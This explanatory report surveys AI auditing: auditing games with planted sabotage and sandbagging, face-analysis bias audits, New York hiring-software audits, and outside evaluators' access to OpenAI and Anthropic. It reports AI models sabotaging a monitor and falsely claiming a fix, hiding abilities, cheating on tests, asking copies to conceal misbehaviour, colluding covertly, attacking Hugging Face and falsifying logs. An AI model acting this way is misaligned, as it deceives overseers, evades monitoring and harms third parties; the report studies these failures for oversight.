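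An auditor can ignore a tool, so more access cannot by itself make a fault harder to find. When the agent did worse with more access, the cause was how it used its tools. In one case, the model cheated on programming tests, and an interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming problems. This was close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The agent also made poor use of some black-box tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own prompts for text completion, it never used the tool. The large gains came when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of such aids to matter less as agents become more capable, so the white-box tools' low scores may be partly due to the limits of one small model.

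"Black-box" is also used broadly here, since the three best tools require control over the start of the model's answer or over the chat format. With only ordinary chat tools, which are closer to what most commercial services offer, the agent missed the fault nearly two times in three.

The experiments therefore support the claim that deeper access lets auditors use more methods, and that these methods make some faults easier to find. They don't show that auditors with deeper access always find more. They also don't test whether internal evidence can establish that a model has no fault, because every model in both experiments had one.

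### Telling faulty models from sound ones

In a real audit, the model may have nothing seriously wrong with it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on five models, three trained to sabotage work at the company and two without that training. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It deleted the patterns the program searched for, then reported that the program was fixed.

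An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from about 700 different instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

In its own report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these did not stand out in the overall summary and barely affected the average scores, since even the models without sabotage training often behaved oddly. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the procedure still needs a person. But they had not trained the saboteurs to hide anything, so the test shows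 only that the procedure can catch a fault that is not deliberately hidden.

Auditors do worse against a team that is trying to fool them. Taylor and colleagues asked auditors which of five models had been trained to hide their abilities during tests. The auditors classified one model correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate. But the result shows how damaging false alarms can be, since the auditors suspected all three harmless models in the first round.

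### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to auditing games is that they use planted faults, while the faults that matter most emerge during ordinary training and may be easier or harder to find.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that brief training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerges over months of varied training could be more diffuse. The best tool in AuditBench, text completion, may also have benefited from how the researchers planted the faults. It has the model write text much like the documents used to plant the fault, and it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on such documents. Models with natural faults usually haven't been trained on 40,000 documents describing those faults.

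A planted fault can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that chose to underperform for its own reasons might plan in text that an auditor could read. But it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which a planted habit cannot do.

Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates a natural fault, so researchers should test auditing tools on many kinds. Their results support this, because a researcher who had used only the models trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, would have thought most of the tools useful. Testing on many kinds reduces the risk of relying on one artificial case, but all 14 planted behaviours are still artificial.

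Auditors can also look for faults that nobody planted. Anthropic has used its agents in the audits of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a joint exercise with OpenAI that looked for reward hacking, among other things. The agents have found real faults, but nobody can say what share they missed because there is no list of all the faults in those models.

The AuditBench models also had a fault that their makers had not intended. While checking 11,060 transcripts from the investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was an error in the training data, where on average 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the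 affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst model, the share of test responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. However, the fault was conspicuous, and the researchers had full access to the data.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both planted and natural faults. It assumes that a model picks up a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them briefly, adjusting only a random fraction p of the weights open to training. She then repeats the training with all of those weights and compares how strongly the behaviour appears:

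R = score after training the fraction p / score after training all the weights

If R is close to 1, the limited training was enough to bring out the behaviour. The auditor compares the result with the result for a similar model without the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model. No model learns anything if p is too small, and every model learns if p is too large.

The method separated five models with planted faults from matching models without them, after ten prompting attacks had failed to do so. It also separated smaller versions of seven AuditBench models, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, from the original Qwen model. Kane and colleagues chose those seven because they clearly showed their planted behaviour. The training examples only had to be related to the fault. For the model that criticized AI regulation, they were arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly.

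Kane and colleagues studied a natural fault in a Qwen model, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Their ordinary test prompts didn't reveal it, although other researchers had found it with a large automated search. With 5% of the weights open to training, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found in the model. The method also picked out a Gemma model from Google that tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation.

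This is some evidence that a method developed on planted faults can work on natural ones. But other researchers had already discovered both natural faults, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a behaviour wouldn't know which examples to write. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The two natural faults were hard to trigger, but nobody had trained the models to conceal them. Nobody has tested auditors on a fault that arises by itself and that the model conceals, because somebody would already have to know about the fault to score them.

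## Do published audits lead to repairs?

Outside auditors depend on the developer to repair the faults they find, but they can press for repairs by warning the developer, publishing their results or going to a regulator. Researchers tested the same companies' face-analysis software before and after publishing an audit. Another kind of evidence comes from New York City, which since 2023 has required employers to publish audits of their hiring software.

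### Face analysis, tested twice

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Existing test collections were poorly suited to revealing errors on darker skin because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. So they assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, in which 46% of the people had darker skin and 45% were women. They ran the test in May 2017 and computed separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women.

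*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. It also tested two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
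|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

The programs improved most for the group that had the highest error rate. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190.

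The audit probably prompted at least some of these repairs. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and all three companies acted within seven months. The larger improvement for darker-skinned women is weaker evidence. A company responding to the audit would concentrate on that group, but ordinary technical progress would also help it most, because it had the most errors to remove.

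Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had tested them in May 2017. They may have improved as much as the audited companies from a worse starting point, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that the data can't show how fast they improved. The researchers also didn't pick them at random. They chose Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the audited companies repaired a fault soon after an audit exposed it, but it can't reliably estimate how much of the repair was due to the audit.

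IBM left the face-analysis market in 2020, and the figures do not measure the other companies' current products. The repair was narrow even at the time. A later study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company could also have tuned its program to the audit's benchmark. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection.

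Repairing one fault can also create another. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr to make its software more accurate on varied faces. The people who uploaded those pictures had no chance to agree to this use. An audit that measured only error rates would count the result as an improvement.

### Compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received certain notices. The auditor must be independent of the employer.

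For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects and compares it with the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, their selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it and can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

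In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had published audit reports or notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

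The evidence doesn't show whether the other 373 broke the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule the other factors. Each employer judges for itself whether its hiring meets this test. Two employers could use the same software but give its output such different weight that only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

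A missing report can therefore have an innocent explanation or an unlawful one. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen to keep its audit private. The report may even be online where a trained student could not find it in half an hour. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate the violation rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

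The sample also leans towards professional jobs, because it came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, and such software often includes automated screening. But nobody knows how much of that software the law covers, so it is again unclear what share of the companies covered by the law published audits.

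The published audits are probably not typical of the unpublished ones. Nearly all the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Yet for *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, some of whom believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool. This does not prove that employers hide bad results, but selective publication would explain why published scores are so much better than auditors' experience suggests.

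### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem when it examined the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

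Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had published an audit, so even a perfect review of them would have missed the employers that withheld theirs.

For the rest, DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this system by phoning the city's information line to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. To complain, a candidate would also need to know that software had assessed the application and that the law covered that software, and usually only the employer knows this. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

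DCWP agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, review published audits more closely and check whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but given how it had looked, that is weak evidence of compliance.

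The Comptroller's review was itself a published audit of a public agency, DCWP, which responded with promises within weeks. Finding out whether it has kept them would require another review.

### Conditions for repair

The two cases suggest that an audit is more likely to lead to a repair if it names a company, uses a measure that others can repeat and reaches the public. Testing again and imposing some consequence for inaction also seem to help. Two cases are too few to show that any of these is necessary, particularly since nobody has measured whether hiring software in New York became fairer.

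Naming a company works best when that company can make the repair. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had built the programs that *Gender Shades* tested, so they could repair them. *Gender Shades* also named the three companies together, and Raji and Buolamwini think this pressured each to keep up with its competitors. Local Law 144 puts the duty on employers, most of whom lease their software from another company. An employer can stop using a biased tool but can't retrain it, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor has access to the training data. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, which protects New York applicants from the software but doesn't repair it.

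Repeated audits can show whether a system has improved only if they measure it the same way. Both face-analysis audits used the same photographs and counted errors in nearly the same way. New York prescribes a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to examine the software, what evidence to gather and how to interpret it. The auditor may also exclude some periods of past data if the report discloses this. If a ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the tool may have become fairer, or the auditor may have chosen different data.

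Missing information about applicants makes the ratios even less reliable. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and also selects 10 of 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 55 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that such gaps could often turn an apparent pass under the four-fifths rule into a failure. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, to avoid misleading figures from very small samples, but auditors have mostly left out Indigenous groups.

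Who controls publication also matters. The *Gender Shades* researchers borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which the finder of a fault warns the company, gives it time to respond and then publishes. On 19 December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper with the company names removed, and they made the results public in February 2018. IBM had an improved version of its software ready by then, so the prospect of publication may have been enough to make it act. In New York, the audited employer publishes the report. It has a reason not to, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator build a case against it.

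A second test by an outsider protects against companies overstating their repairs. When IBM repeated the *Gender Shades* test, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% for the same product. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, while the outside researchers counted every answer for a face the program detected. A customer who read only IBM's figure would have thought the fault was almost gone.

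New York's yearly audits could serve as repeated tests, but some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result. DCWP keeps no public collection of the reports, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save copies themselves. They lost one report because its publisher removed it before they had saved it properly.

The face-analysis companies faced bad publicity and critical letters from politicians and civil-rights groups, but the audit carried no legal penalty. Local Law 144 sets penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but these are for failing to audit, publish or notify, not for using a biased tool. The Comptroller's 17 potential violations also concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and where employers posted the results. Correcting them all would improve the reports but might not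 change any software.

The penalty may even be too small to make employers publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore save money by not publishing it. Lawmakers could change this by penalizing employers who keep using a tool after a bad audit, or by having auditors send their reports directly to the city. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

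LAION's removal of abuse images after the Stanford audit met most of the same conditions. The last condition was much stronger in that case because the images were illegal to possess.

### Reporting a flaw to every developer it affects

In December 2017, the *Gender Shades* researchers sent a warning to three companies. Amazon and Kairos, which were not among them, had the same kind of fault in August 2018, six months after the results became public. Naming some developers can therefore leave others to discover the same fault themselves or ignore it.

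*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a way to close this gap for general-purpose AI systems. Anyone who finds a flaw would describe it in a standard report, with enough detail for others to reproduce it. Developers would run programs to receive these reports and promise not to take legal action against people who search for flaws in good faith. A shared channel would pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw. Sharing reports matters for flaws such as jailbreaks, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

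The proposal would provide a repeatable description of the flaw and a list of companies to notify, but it would not penalize a developer that does nothing. Its publication does not show that developers repair more flaws when they receive reports this way. Ahmed and colleagues warned four developers about book extraction, and 90 days later the method still worked on some of the systems.

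## How much do outside auditors of AI developers get to see?

*Gender Shades* required only a set of photographs and access to commercial products. That access reveals little about whether a leading AI developer protects its models from theft, monitors the agents it uses internally or runs the safety tests it describes in public. Auditors can learn those things only from inside the company, and so far the company has usually decided how much to show them.

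Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to cover four kinds of risk: misuse of their systems, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. For each, the auditor would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Testing a single product is not enough, because a public chatbot may refuse every request for help with a cyberattack while engineers run the same model internally with its safeguards switched off.

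A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates what inside access can add. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. An outsider who could only send questions to ChatGPT could not have found it. OpenAI later told them it had repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

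Inside access also matters because models can sometimes recognize a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by telling it that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it recognized a test of its behaviour. None of the comparison samples did. A good result under those conditions may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo concludes, in a paper summarized in its *All Governances Papers*, that outside evaluators will need access to a model's internal activity to deal with this.

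### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They regarded this as the peak of industry practice in January 2026, and recommend it as the minimum for every developer whose systems are within a year of the best. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the organization. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

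At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons, and Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research to make both feasible.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every agent working on its internal code. An auditor at the lowest level might read the company's description of the monitor and test a copy of it. With AAL-2 access, she might inspect the logs and question the engineers. To reach AAL-4, she would have to establish that the company isn't running other agents on computers it hasn't shown her, which would probably require an independent record of what all its computers are doing.

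The levels are a proposal, and no official body awards them. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce. All three organizations examine developers' systems and could benefit if audits became routine, but they also know first-hand what developers share.

### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, based mainly on access to the model. METR says OpenAI supplied the finished model and a version without its usual safeguards, both through an online interface, and the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also answered METR's risk questionnaire in writing and supplied a guide to setting up its coding software for tests.

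METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR sets the model many tasks of known length, fits a curve of success against length and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. But Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

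| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper limit exceeded five years of full-time work. Cheating also complicated METR's test of the earlier GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that excluding cheating lowered that model's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6.

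METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The independent auditor's main conclusion therefore relied partly on the developer's figures, as one would expect at a low level of assurance.

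The evaluation also noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. In one kind of incident OpenAI had reported, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious this was, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches such things, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR recognizes that this inference is weak if worse behaviour is harder to detect. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR thinks testing a model before release cannot settle the question, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems.

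OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material. It did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

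### The attack on Hugging Face

Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in attacking software. It meant to keep them apart, but some found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

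ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the prescribed way, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their task and unethical. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check the agents were trying to get around.

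Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first offered them two days and then invited them back twice, for six days in total between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

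The outside auditors also could not query the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but for the exercise OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. An audit of the product that customers use would have revealed little about either group of agents.

The return visits improved the findings considerably. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. To check that the new collection was complete,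 they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the collection for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens, so the investigators could not have read them in six days. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would mostly have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials but did not make clear that the action was malicious and deceptive.

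The reading agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. METR could not rule out that the reading agents deliberately misled the investigators. It noticed no case of this but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The records were not fully reliable either, because the attacking agents had falsified entries about their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique and might have missed more skilful falsification.

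The investigators and OpenAI agreed beforehand on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread, whether it was part of a broader pattern or whether the planned repairs would prevent another. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed access to data from only one week.

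METR's own account partly supports the complaint. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. But METR found the company "very forthcoming" within that scope. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The investigators had no mandate to look for a pattern of such incidents.

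### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the internal activity of models. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms published by OpenAI and Apollo at length. In outline, they are:

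| Organization | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring data; approved staff | Two public reports, from which OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run; no staff listed | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
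| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; selected models, tests and safety documents; approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems; no staff listed | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's task is closer to consulting than to auditing, as Zvi also notes. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and OpenAI hopes to agree with METR on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

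Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to removing material from the reports, and Apollo may tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions.

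If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule keeps Apollo from reporting gossip as a finding, but an employee's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Critics immediately compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and none can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive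 conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams. Zvi welcomes the choice of organizations but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Brundage and colleagues consider a main purpose of auditing a company.

Restrictions on staff matter more because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Zvi reports that the company's stated reason was improper sharing of information during work with outsiders. The letter gives only the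 researchers' side of a dispute in which they have an obvious interest. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less to an auditor.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list. The agreements do give outsiders more access than METR had in June, including to training records and versions of models from partway through training.

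The dispute sharpened in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained about his team's access. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access planned for Apollo and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said that assessors have access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

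Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit lies. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo's access is too limited for its task. Records from one stage of training can show what that stage rewarded, but not how finished models behaved while employees were using them, which is the subject of one of Apollo's four claims. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be more honest than reporting no problems on thin evidence, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that there were none. Apollo's report has no announced date.

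### Anthropic's offer

Anthropic made a similar promise before OpenAI did. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, partly to verify any agreement to slow down development. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

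Anthropic's offer on publication is close to what OpenAI agreed with Apollo. Its offer of access is broader, because it is defined by what Anthropic's own staff can see rather than by a list of agreed claims and models. But Altman's promise was equally broad until OpenAI signed contracts, so a fair comparison will need the terms that evaluators at Anthropic actually work under. Anthropic already allows some outside testing. METR lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, among those it carried out in partnership with the developer.

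Two academics whom Krywko interviewed doubt that the plan would produce independent audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves the right to remove material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects that decisions about what to remove will be political and commercial.

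They also worry that auditors who share an office and a social life with employees will find it hard to criticize them. This conflicts with the complaint that OpenAI's auditors see too little of the staff. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people more than documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. An auditor who worked at the company for a limited time could interview anyone she chose and still keep her distance, which is perhaps easier to arrange than full independence or full access.

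### Laws and pledges

OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that under the accord it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that let its auditors see very little would face criticism but no penalty under it.

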